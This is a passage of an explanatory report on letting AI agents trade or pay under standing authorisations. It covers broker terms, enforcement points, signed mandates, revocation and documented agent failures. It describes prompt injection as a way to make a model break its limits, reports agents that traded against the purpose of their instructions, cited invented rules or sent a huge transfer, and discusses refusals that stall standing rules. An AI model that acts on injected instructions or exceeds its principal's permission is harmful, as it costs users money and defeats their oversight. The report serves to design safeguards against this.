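Robinhood places responsibility on the customer in all these products. The customer assumes "all risk" for the orders her agent places and has to monitor the account herself. Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit outside agents. In the July agreement, it adds that its own agent isn't an investment adviser, that the tester directs the strategy, and that, as far as the law allows, Robinhood isn't liable for investment losses. The tester is also responsible for trading patterns that amount to market manipulation, even if she didn't intend them, and for trades placed while the approval setting was unavailable because Robinhood was still building it.

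Roberts reports that Robinhood compares acting on an agent's suggestions to acting on something from the internet or a friend. The comparison fits an outside agent better than one in the app, because Robinhood selects the in-app agent's models and provides its tools, skills and memory. The agent can also place the order, which a friend who suggests a stock doesn't usually do. Whether terms like these would hold up in court depends on agency and consumer protection law.

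Robinhood's support team can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did, and help resolve disputes. This should work well for agents in the app, since Robinhood logged every prompt and action during testing. With an outside agent, the conversation takes place on another company's system, so Robinhood may see only the order.

### Other brokers

Coinbase, a crypto exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026. It lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude connect to a customer's account to trade, make payments and run longer tasks within limits the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital also lets AI assistants analyse a portfolio and start trades on its platform. Of the three companies, eToro has the clearest limit, which is the budget of the agent's sub-account.

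The table compares these with Robinhood's products on the terms that matter most for a standing authorisation. "Not reported" means the news coverage of the product omits the point, though the broker may well have a rule on it.

| Product | What triggers action | Limits the user can set | Approval by default | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | A request, or a rule the agent keeps | Money in the dedicated account | Depends on the agent; Robinhood's own setting is still rolling out | Disconnecting the agent |
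| Robinhood, in-app agent | A request; Loops to follow | Money in the dedicated account, and reportedly an amount at a time | Yes | Pausing or disabling the agent |
| Robinhood, credit card | A request, or a condition such as a price | Monthly limit, compulsory without approval | No | Deleting the virtual card |
| Coinbase for Agents | A request to a connected assistant | Yes, but the kinds are not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
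| eToro | The customer's own agent | Sub-account budget, from $200 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Public | Criteria the customer sets | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scalable Capital | A request to a connected assistant | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Roberts lists Public among the firms whose customers can connect their own agents, while Finder says that Public keeps its AI inside its own app. Public may offer both. Finder also describes two alternatives, Webull and SoFi's Composer. Webull lets customers connect outside agents and supports futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's agents couldn't trade in November. Composer carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed, so it may suit the technology rule better than an agent would.

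The News International describes a standard set of controls emerging across the industry, including caps on order size, blocks on withdrawals, bans on borrowing to trade, and approval before the agent sells long-term holdings. It names no firm that offers all of them, and Robinhood doesn't appear to. Robinhood's tools for outside agents in June included no way to withdraw money, but its July terms allowed margin accounts, and its approval setting covers either every trade or none. The investor might want an approval rule only for long-term holdings, so that the agent could trim shares she bought this year but would have to ask before selling ones she has held for a decade.

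### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

The companies that make AI models also decide what an agent will do with a user's money, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both cautious. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which operates websites for its users, in July and said it had trained the agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. In August, Anthropic blocked the trial version of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, from financial services websites and had it ask before buying anything. A little over a year later, Robinhood was offering both companies' models to customers as trading agents.

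Robinhood tells customers who want to connect ChatGPT to switch on Developer Mode first. According to OpenAI's 2025 guide to that mode, ChatGPT by default needed the user's confirmation before using a tool to change anything. A customer could therefore have to approve an action in ChatGPT even if Robinhood didn't require it. But this safeguard is part of ChatGPT, so she could lose it if she moved the same rule to another company's agent.

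A model that refuses trades or asks for confirmation causes more trouble under a standing authorisation than with a one-off instruction. If an agent refuses to sell ten shares this afternoon, the investor sees the refusal and can place the order herself. If it refuses to apply the 35% rule in the middle of the night, technology stays at 37.5% until she notices. A confirmation request has the same effect when nobody is there to answer it. A customer who sets up a rule should test the whole sequence once with a small trade, and again when the model changes.

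The two arrangements also differ in how her data is handled. Anthropic supplied the model for Robinhood's employee test under a contract that barred it from training on the testers' data. With an outside agent, the data leaves Robinhood's systems and the AI provider's own terms apply. Since the agent can read all her Robinhood accounts, that data may include holdings the rule doesn't cover.

### How many people use them

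Robinhood's figures show rapid growth from a very small base. The Information reported the July figure in the table, and Finder reported the last one. Both attribute their figures to Robinhood.

| Date in 2026 | Opened | Share of Robinhood's customers | Activity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 accounts | About 0.25% | None |
| Late September | Accounts for over 150,000 customers | About 0.5% | Almost 30 million tool uses a day |
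| By November | Accounts for about 200,000 customers | About 0.7% | More than $1.6 billion in trades |

Opening an account is weak evidence that an agent trades in it. There is no minimum deposit, and in July Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research. Others were comparing an agent's results with their own or having several agents compete. Customers were mostly using the accounts to experiment.

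Robinhood's figure of 30 million a day counts uses of its tools, which include looking up a price or a balance, although Roberts describes agents as "transacting" that many times a day. If every use were a trade, the $1.6 billion total would average only about $53 a trade if it covered one day, and about $5 if it covered ten. An agent that checked a rule every minute and used three tools each time would generate 1,170 tool uses in a regular trading day without placing an order, so about 26,000 such agents would account for all 30 million.

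The $1.6 billion is the best measure of actual trading, and it is about $8,000 for each customer who opened an account. The investor's $8,400 sale alone would exceed that average. The $1.6 billion is also "notional", which for options can mean the value of the underlying shares instead of the much smaller price of the contract, so customers may have put in less than that.

For comparison, Robinhood's automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a percentage fee, had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April, after about a year. The asset figure matches the trading figure by coincidence, since it measures money held rather than money traded. The older service shows that many people will let company-run software manage their portfolios.

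Robinhood has a reason to want agents to trade often. It charges no commission on stocks, and most of its revenue in early 2026 came from trading activity, largely through payments from the firms it sends customers' orders to. The Information points out that agents could benefit Robinhood by increasing overall trading, even if it earned less on each of their trades. Robinhood earns little from a rule that trades twice a year, so customers have reason to be wary of example strategies that trade much more often than their goals require.

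None of these figures shows how many customers have turned approvals off or given an agent a lasting rule. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) quotes Fatehpuria as saying at the product's launch that "some people are doing rebalancing". So people were using agents for the same kind of task as the investor, but they could have been approving every trade.

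## Enforcing, renewing and withdrawing the permission

The investor can put the limit "never take technology shares below 30%" in the agent's instructions, where the language model reads it along with everything else she has told it. She can also put it in a program outside the model that can check every order before it reaches the broker. Such a program is called an enforcement point, and it can block an order even when the model has got the limit wrong.

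A model can break a written instruction through ordinary errors. It might apply the 30% to one account when she meant all of them, lose track of the limit over a long conversation, or treat a later remark as overriding it. It might also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is known as prompt injection. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases by AI agents. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it classes every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

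The instruction is still worth writing, because without it the agent would keep proposing orders that the enforcement point blocks. It may also be the only place to state a preference that no program can test, such as "avoid companies that seem badly run".

### One order from proposal to execution

Suppose technology has reached 37.5% of the investor's $112,000 portfolio, and her agent proposes to sell $8,400 of it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* splits the checking between a program that decides and a program that enforces the decision. With her rule, the order would go through these steps:

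1. The agent sends a request that names the account, the shares, the quantity and the order type.
2. The enforcement point holds the request and asks the decision program about it.
3. The decision program gets her holdings and prices from the broker, works out the percentage again, and confirms that the sale would leave technology at 30% or more. It also confirms that her permission is still in force.
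4. It answers permit, deny, hold or escalate. "Hold" means that a required condition is still missing, and "escalate" means that a person has to decide.
5. If the answer is permit, it issues an approval tied to that exact order.
6. Just before sending the order, the enforcement point checks that nobody has changed it and that the approval is still current.
7. The broker executes the order and reports the result.

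In step 3, the decision program has to get its own figures. If it accepted the agent's figure of 37.5% for technology, an agent that had misread the portfolio would pass the check. In step 6, the enforcement point can compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from the details of the order. Changing 40 shares to 400 changes the hash, so the approval no longer matches the order.

None of this helps if the agent can reach the broker another way. An agent with its own API key could send the order directly, so the enforcement point should hold the key instead. The broker is the best place for the check because every order must pass through it. But Robinhood's tools for outside agents can't store a rule like hers, so for now she would have to run the percentage check elsewhere and use the broker only to confine the agent to a dedicated account.

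A broker's usual checks test only whether the account can make a trade, so they can't replace a check on whether the principal allowed it. For example, a broker may offer the account credit even though the principal has forbidden the agent to borrow.

Some experimental evidence supports checking permissions outside the agent. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose that a model should only suggest financial actions, and that an independent program should decide whether to issue a single-use token for each one. The token is tied to the exact action, the agent, the mandate, the version of the rules and an expiry time. They tested three set-ups on 48 scripted cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. 36 cases included an attempt to get an unauthorised action through, for instance by raising the amount, changing the recipient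 or reusing an old approval.

| Set-up | Attacks accepted, out of 36 | Legitimate actions accepted, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No independent check | 36 | 8 |
| Checks in the software that runs the agent | 20 | 8 |
| Independent check with single-use tokens | 0 | 8 |

These figures show that the design works as written, but not how often a real model would exceed a limit in its instructions. The researchers call the middle set-up "prompt policy", but no language model took part in the test. They also built that set-up without any defence against reused approvals or changes made after the check, so it was bound to fail some of the attacks. As they point out, perfect scores are expected when a safeguard is either compulsory or missing.

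The design gives each refusal a fixed reason code, separate from the model's own explanation. This would help even a careful investor. If the program blocks a sale because a price is missing, she learns that from the code and doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### What a signed mandate proves

An enforcement point that the investor set up can look up her permission, but a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent can't, so it needs proof sent with the order. A signed mandate is a record of what the principal allowed, with a digital signature that others can check. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches.

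AP2 is an open standard for such mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure login. When Google donated it, it also released version 0.2, the version currently documented, which added payments made while the user is absent. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would base its own specifications on AP2 and a related standard from Mastercard.

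The user sees and approves the final basket if she is present, or approves two "open" mandates in advance if she will be absent. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the company that supplies her payment details, to the merchant's payment processor and sometimes to the card network. The agent drafts both mandates, and she confirms them on a screen that runs without AI, perhaps with a fingerprint. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

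The payment mandate can include most of the limits a standing authorisation needs:

| AP2 constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment |
| Budget | The total across all payments under the mandate |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times |
| Allowed payees | Who can receive the money |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account the agent may use |
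| Execution date | The earliest and latest dates for a payment |

An open mandate also contains the agent's public key, which ties the mandate to that agent. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs a "closed" mandate for the exact purchase and sends both mandates to the merchant. The merchant can then check that the signatures are genuine, that the open mandate names this agent, that the basket is the one it offered, and that the purchase meets every constraint. The payment companies run similar checks on the amount and payee. A program that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, which is safer than ignoring it.

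The standard is still unclear about units. The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read this as cents would cap payments at about a dollar. The budget constraint doesn't specify dollars or cents. Whoever checks a budget also needs a record of every earlier payment under the mandate.

AP2's protection against double spending is weaker than the rest of the design. The company behind the shopping agent must stop it from using one mandate for several purchases at once, but payment companies "may" reject the extra purchases and are not required to. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, it would make more sense to require someone else to do that check.

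A signature also proves less about intent than AP2's documentation suggests with the phrase "non-repudiable proof of intent". A woman might ask for running shoes for her daughter, and the agent might draft a mandate for a limited-edition gold sneaker in a women's size nine. If she confirms without reading closely, the signature shows that she approved the gold sneaker, though she never wanted it. A signature also can't show that a user understood the terms or still wants the purchase three weeks later.

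Under one of AP2's two models, the agent's provider signs the mandate with its own key after obtaining the user's consent, so the merchant has to rely on the provider's claim that the user agreed. Signed mandates are much better at settling narrower disputes. For example, if an agent pays $250 under a mandate with a $200 maximum, the record shows who broke the limit.

The 35% rule wouldn't fit into AP2 as it stands, because the standard covers merchants and baskets rather than portfolios. Developers can add new constraints, but they must define exactly how each one is evaluated. For this rule, they would have to specify which companies count as technology and which prices to use. Every broker that checked the mandate would also have to support the new constraint.

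Work on card payments is further along. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, has released a draft framework for agent payments for comment. The framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Authority that can shrink

A signed mandate records what the principal allowed on the day she signed it. Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) adds a way to reduce an agent's authority when the reasons for trusting it weaken. The principal sets a ceiling, and software works out how much of it the agent may use at the moment. In the paper's notation,

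A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P), and A_eff can never exceed A.

Here A is the ceiling and A_eff is the authority in force now. X is the current state of the agent and the market, E* is the evidence that still applies, C is the set of claims that this evidence supports, and P is the policy that turns those claims into limits.

Valid evidence may stop applying when conditions change. Suppose a broker tested an agent in markets where prices moved by less than 2% a day, and prices then begin moving by 5% a day. The tests don't cover these conditions, so they no longer support the claim that the agent trades safely. The policy may then require smaller orders or human approval.

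The table applies the paper's list of trading limits to the investor's rule. The figures are invented.

| Limit | Her ceiling | In force during a turbulent week |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Sell technology shares, buy the named bond fund | The same |
| Largest order | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Maximum exposure | No single company above 10% of the portfolio after a trade | The same |
| Borrowing | None | None |
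| Approval | Only above $10,000 | Every order |
| Passing authority to other agents | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Where the agent may trade | Her live brokerage account | The same |
| End date | Twelve months | The same |

When markets calm down, or new tests cover turbulent markets, the software can restore the agent's authority up to the ceiling. Only the principal, or someone acting with her authority, can raise the ceiling. Two principals with the same agent and evidence may have different limits, because one's policy might stop all trading in a turbulent week while the other's only requires approval.

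An order can get approval just before the limits change. ACCA therefore gives the authority in force a version number, which increases whenever that authority expands or shrinks. In the paper's example, an order gets approval under version 41 and waits in a queue. Before the software sends it, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A program that relied on the old approval would still send the order, but an enforcement point that compares the version numbers rejects it, and the agent has to apply again under version 42. A system that checked only for policy edits would have missed the change, because nobody edited the policy.

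A single version number covers all of an agent's limits, so a change to its options trading limits would also cancel a pending approval to sell shares. The version number can also fail to reflect a relevant change. In another of the paper's examples, an $8,000 order is within a $10,000 limit but also needs clearance from a compliance team. If the team withdraws its clearance, the limit and the version number stay the same. The paper proposes an additional version number for such cases, but its prototype doesn't include one.

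The tests used only scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The prototype refused actions that nobody had expressly permitted, reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. The tests didn't show that ACCA prevents harmful behaviour in general. They also can't show what happens when the monitoring misses a change, in which case the version would stay at 41 and the order would go through.

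ACCA and the design by Gong and colleagues both prevent the model from granting itself authority. ACCA determines how much authority an agent should currently have, while Gong and colleagues' single-use token determines whether one exact action may go ahead. For the investor's rule, fixed limits and a check on each order would probably provide most of the control needed. ACCA is more useful to the retirement saver, whose agent uses judgement to choose funds, but he couldn't supply the evidence himself, so a broker or an independent tester would have to.

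Neither design can check whether the permission was sensible to begin with. Gong and colleagues distinguish rules that a program can enforce, claims that it can only record on someone's word, and judgements that people have to make. A $10,000 cap is a rule, and a statement that the investor approved it is a claim. Whether 35% in technology is too much for her is a judgement.

### When a permission should lapse

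A permission can become outdated even if the agent follows it. The investor might lose her job and need cash more than bonds. The saver might retire and start withdrawing money, or die while his agent keeps switching funds. The agent's provider might replace the model, or markets might move outside the range in which anyone has tested the agent. A broker can detect a turbulent market and respond to a new model if the provider reports the change.

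| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Any change, eventually, including a death | Changes before the date | The rule may be off when she needs it |
| Periodic renewal | Changes the principal thinks of when asked, and a death, since nobody confirms | Changes between renewals, and careless confirmations | Her time at each renewal |
| Review after an event | Detectable changes, often within minutes | Job loss, illness and anything else nobody reports | Monitoring, false alarms and pauses at bad moments |

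An expiry date ends the permission even if nobody notices a change, but it does so without consulting the principal. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the sample open mandates in AP2's documentation last one hour. An hour may be enough to buy a pair of sneakers, but technology shares might take a year to reach 35%. If the investor's rule lapses in January and technology passes 35% in February, the agent does not act. Warning the investor a month before the expiry date would reduce that risk.

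With periodic renewal, the principal confirms the existing terms at intervals, and the permission ends if she doesn't respond. A simple model can help her choose the interval. Let a be the cost of one renewal in time and trouble, λ the number of relevant changes in her life per year, h the yearly cost of running an outdated rule, and T the number of years between renewals. A change happens, on average, halfway between two renewals, so the expected yearly cost is

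a / T + λhT / 2

which is lowest when T = √(2a / λh).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a renewal takes $10 worth of her time, her circumstances change once every five years, and an outdated rule would cost her $600 a year. The best interval between renewals is then about five months.

| Interval | Yearly cost of renewing | Expected yearly cost of an outdated rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
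| 1 month | $120 | $5 | $125 |
| 5 months | $24 | $25 | $49 |
| 12 months | $10 | $60 | $70 |
| 24 months | $5 | $120 | $125 |

In the model, she reads the terms at every renewal. If she instead overlooks a change at half of her renewals, an outdated rule on a yearly cycle lasts 18 months on average instead of six. So a renewal message should list what the agent has done under the rule since the last renewal and include a question about whether anything has changed, not just a "renew" button.

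Reviews after an event are much faster, but they can stop a rule just when it is needed. The investor wants her agent to sell when technology stocks surge, which often happens in turbulent markets. If turbulence switched the rule off, she could be left with 45% of her money in technology. Requiring her approval for each sale is better than stopping the rule completely, as long as she is available to give it.

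How much a new model matters depends on what the model does. ACCA allows for three responses when an agent changes. A firm can restrict the agent until someone tests it again, let it keep only the powers that existing evidence still supports, or leave its authority unchanged if the earlier tests explicitly covered the change. If ordinary code runs the 35% rule and the model only writes explanations of each sale, replacing the model is no reason to suspend the rule. The saver's model chooses his funds, so its replacement should go back to only proposing trades until he or the provider has checked its choices.

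The three methods work well together. The investor could set a twelve-month expiry date, confirm the terms halfway through, and have the rule require approval for each sale if the model or the market changes sharply. The saver could also name a relative who can pause his agent but can't trade, since the relative would probably hear of his illness or death long before the plan provider did.

### Withdrawing it

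Telling the agent to stop is the weakest way to revoke a permission, because it relies on the model following the instruction. The principal should withdraw the permission at the enforcement point or the broker, so that new orders fail whatever the agent does. She should then cancel any open orders before revoking the agent's API key or token. Without the key or token, the agent may be unable to cancel open orders, and she would have to do it herself.

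What happens to the $8,400 sale depends on how far it has got.

| Where the order is | What revocation does |
|---|---|
| Proposed but not yet checked | The enforcement point refuses it |
| Approved and waiting in a queue | The enforcement point stops it only if it checks again before sending |
| At the broker, unfilled | The order stays live until someone cancels it |
| Partly filled | Cancelling stops the rest, but the shares already sold stay sold |
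| Filled | The sale stands, and buying the shares back means paying the current price |

Pausing an automation at Robinhood, for example, doesn't cancel orders the broker already has (the third row), though many people would expect a stop button to do that too. A broker could offer two buttons, one that stops new orders and one that also cancels open ones.

Cancelling everything can also be wrong. Under the investor's rule, the agent sells technology shares and then buys a bond fund. If she revokes the permission between the two trades, she ends up with $8,400 in cash. That may suit someone who has just lost her job, but not someone who only wanted to switch to a different agent. The stop screen should show her the unfinished purchase and let her decide whether to complete it.

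If the investor revokes her permission in the short gap between the final check and the broker's acceptance of the order, the order can still go through even though every check worked properly. The ACCA paper acknowledges that comparing version numbers before sending the order can't close this gap by itself. The broker would have to compare the version and accept the order in a single step. Delays can be longer when several systems keep their own copies of the permission. If a copy can be up to five minutes old, an order may pass for up to five minutes after she revokes the permission. For large trades, the enforcement point should check the original permission and refuse the order if it can't do so.

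Signed mandates are harder to withdraw, because a merchant can verify the signature without contacting the user. AP2's documentation recommends that shopping agents give users a way to manage their active mandates, but doesn't set out a procedure for revoking one or telling merchants it has been revoked. Payment companies may invalidate payment tokens already issued, so a user who changes her mind should contact her card provider as well as the agent's maker. A short expiry period limits the problem, since a one-hour mandate will expire within an hour of her changing her mind.

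In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, writes that a person must be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. He lists this among the work still to be done, along with reliable ways to prove what a user authorised.

Until then, a principal can test how revocation works at her own broker. She could have the agent place an order to sell one share at well above the current price, withdraw the permission, and see whether the order is still open. She could then ask the agent to place another order, which the broker should refuse.

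## How standing authorisations fail in use

An agent can lose the principal's money even when its limits hold and the stop button works, and the right safeguard depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudged the facts | A share split makes technology look like 36.4% of the investor's portfolio when it is 30%, and her agent sells | A program that gets its own holdings and prices |
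| The agent acted outside the permission | The saver's agent has already switched $3,000 this month, loses track of the total and switches another $900 | An enforcement point that keeps the total |
| The agent stayed inside the permission but worked against its purpose | The saver's agent moves his money, $900 at a time, into a fund that tracks the same index for ten times the fee | A more specific permission, or a careful reading of the monthly list |
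| The agent repeated a small error many times | An agent that trades every ten minutes pays $2 too much each time, which costs nearly $20,000 a year | A count limit, or a report that adds up the costs |

In the share-split example, the investor has $30,000 of technology in a $100,000 portfolio, including $10,000 in one chipmaker. The chipmaker splits each share into two at half the price. If the agent has the new number of shares but the old price, it values the chipmaker holding at $20,000. It then applies the rule correctly to the wrong figures, with technology at $40,000 out of $110,000.

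Agents that trade crypto have already failed in some of these ways. DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading platforms for AI agents, has published records of two of them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and still cited the strategy three weeks later. The deletion removed the text from the user's settings but not from the agent's memory.

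The group's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that some agents in testing worked against the purpose of their instructions. They treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target and traded back towards it every time they ran. The instruction set only a maximum, so an agent holding less than 33% had no need to trade. Each trade on the platform cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent with $10,000 that traded $100 twelve times an hour would pay about $660 a day.

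A program can detect some of these failures from the agent's records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider set money aside to back specific promises, such as "no payment above the cap". If the records show a breach, the user gets a fixed payout. Across three sets of test tasks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. That rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded approvals and actions as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. The insurance could cover the saver's extra $900 switch, but not a general promise to act in his interest, because it excludes rules that need interpretation.

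### Small errors, many times

If each action has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in n actions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Actions | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 2, such as the investor's sales in a quiet year | 2% |
| 36, or three trades a month for a year | 30% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250, or a check every trading day for a year | 92% |
| 390, or a run every minute for one trading day | 98% |

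To keep the chance of at least one error in 100 actions below 5%, an agent's error rate would have to be about one in 2,000. An agent that seems reliable in a dozen trials can therefore be unreliable under a year-long permission.

But real errors aren't independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the investor's agent has the wrong list of technology companies, and that a wrong list makes all of its next 100 actions wrong. The average is still one error per 100 actions. The chance of any error falls from 63% to 1%, but a wrong list causes 100 errors. If each error costs $50, the expected loss is $50 in both cases, but she would rarely lose more than $200 with independent errors and would lose $5,000 with the wrong list.

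Errors cluster because the same model reads the same data and instructions each time. In another DX test, the platform eliminated its smallest crypto token and compensated its holders. The agents saw the price crash, overlooked the compensation and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token could have paid more. All those orders came from one misunderstanding, which the developers fixed by explaining the payout before the crash.

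An agent that reads its own earlier reasoning can also repeat an error, because a rule it invented can later look like an established one. Before launch, 57% of the agents' decisions to sell cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Barton and colleagues cut the figure to 3% by removing law-like wording from the instructions and stating that past decisions were not precedents.

Clustering also means that a saver whose agent has done well for a month has learned less than the number of trades suggests. Barton and colleagues found that treating every trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, because trades opened on the same day are affected by the same market conditions. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so 100 such trades provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

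### Agents that traded for weeks

In 2025, researchers began testing language models in live markets instead of on past data. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days between August and October. All used the same software, which turned market information into prompts and the models' answers into portfolio weights. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared different agent designs over two months and found that design affected the agents' behaviour more than any other factor.

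In the second test, one agent had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 trading Tesla shares, and another had 2.45 trading bitcoin. The Sharpe ratio divides an investment's return above a risk-free rate by its volatility, and investors usually consider a long-run figure above 1 good. But the test lasted only two months. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 2.4 here, so the bitcoin result is only one standard error above zero. The Tesla result is further from zero, but it was chosen as a highlight from many combinations of agent and asset.

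The DX platforms provide much larger samples, and worse results.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August, and still running |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 over the whole period |
| Money | Users' own ether, a cryptocurrency | Mostly $10,000 each in simulated money, at live prices |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures, which allow trading with borrowed money |
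| Result | The median account lost 51%, and 16.2% made a profit | Realised losses of $217,000 by 26 July |

In DX Terminal Pro, users set five sliders for things like risk and trade size and could add a strategy in their own words. After that, only the agents could choose ordinary trades, so the standing authorisation gave them a great deal of discretion. Code outside the model blocked any trade above the user's maximum size, and the agents had no power to withdraw funds. These limits worked, but the typical user still lost half their money, and most of the losses probably fell within what users had authorised.

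Fees could account for much of that. At 2.3% a trade, buying and selling the whole account 15 times would halve it even if prices never moved. Users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the total loss was smaller than the median account suggests. Perhaps the biggest accounts did better, or many owners withdrew ether that their agents had never traded.

Fees account for less of the DXAP losses, which would still have been $148,000 without them. Over four days in August, DXAP's agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The researchers drew that sample from a leaderboard, so it may over-represent successful traders.

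The losses came partly from a lasting permission, the risk level that users chose when they set up an agent. The agents borrowed according to that level whatever the market was doing. Median leverage was five times the money committed, both in calm markets and in markets nearly six times as volatile. At that leverage, a 20% move in the wrong direction wipes out the money committed. Forced closures, which happen when losses have used up nearly all of that money, ended only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Most of the positions were simulated, and the simulator forced closures later than the real exchange would have. A risk level that is reasonable when chosen can become reckless within a month if the market changes, and nothing in the system prompted users to revisit it.

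Simple code helped more than better instructions. Agents that calculated how far the price could move before a forced closure still traded the same size. In a recalculation of past trades, an automatic exit after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, though not enough to make the agents profitable. In one 48-hour period, a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions without their intended protective exit.

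The effect of a user's settings varied between the platforms. In DX Terminal Pro, a low setting for trading activity restrained an agent even if the written strategy called for frequent trading. In DXAP, the written strategy often overrode the slider, and agents traded far more than it indicated. A principal who sets a slider to "rarely" may think they have set a limit when the software lets the agent exceed it.

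Luck makes it hard to judge an agent from a trial. Barton and colleagues gave groups of agents identical instructions and found a spread of about $3,500 in their results. Shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. In a separate test on 416 recorded market situations, three leading models made decisions of indistinguishable quality. When models had to trade and saw the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%.

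These tests are good evidence against giving an agent an open-ended instruction to make money in a volatile market. They are much weaker evidence about the 35% rule, which leaves the agent few choices and might lead to two trades a year. None lasted as long as the investor's twelve-month permission, and none compared agents under standing authorisations with similar agents that needed approval for each trade. The DX data are weak evidence that specific permissions work better. Users who gave their agents exit conditions or changes to particular settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked them to outperform or pick winners. But the users weren't assigned at random, and people who write precise instructions may also know more about trading.

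### The $250,000 tip

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a few hundred dollars in crypto but sent hundreds of thousands instead. The agent put the amount at about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). The agent's builder, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, puts it at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, his account of the incident, written under the name pashpashpash.

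Pash had given the agent a crypto wallet holding $50,000, a social media account and freedom to do as it liked. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in its name and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who asked for money.

Then the agent's session crashed because a tool name exceeded 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It learned from them that it gave tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million. When a man asked for about $320 for his uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance afterwards, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it all.

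Public blockchain records show the transfer, but the explanation rests on Pash's word. The dollar value is also uncertain. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the tokens at $441,000 then, but reports that the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for $40,000. There weren't enough buyers at the quoted price for a sale that size, so $40,000 is the better guide to what a quick sale would have raised.

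A $1,000 cap on each transfer would have stopped it on any of these valuations, without interfering with the agent's usual gifts.

| Limit | Would it have stopped the transfer? |
|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap of $1,000 | Yes, if a program outside the model valued the tokens |
| Period cap of $5,000 | Yes, if the program included the proposed transfer in the total |
| List of approved recipients | Yes, but it would also have blocked gifts to strangers |
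| Count limit | No, because this was a single transfer |
| Loss limit | No, because it takes effect after a loss |
| Dedicated account | No, because the tokens were already in it |

Surprisingly, the dedicated account did not limit how much Pash could lose. Strangers could add to the wallet, so the amount at risk grew without any decision by him, beyond the $50,000 he had put in and could reasonably have thought was the most he could lose. Before relying on a dedicated account as a limit, it is worth checking whether dividends, refunds or gifts can build up in it.

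Pash had also told the agent to "make no mistakes", but such an instruction does little when an agent doesn't recognise its mistake. This agent had misjudged its balance and presumably found nothing wrong with the transfer. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have revealed the error.

### Whether people keep watching

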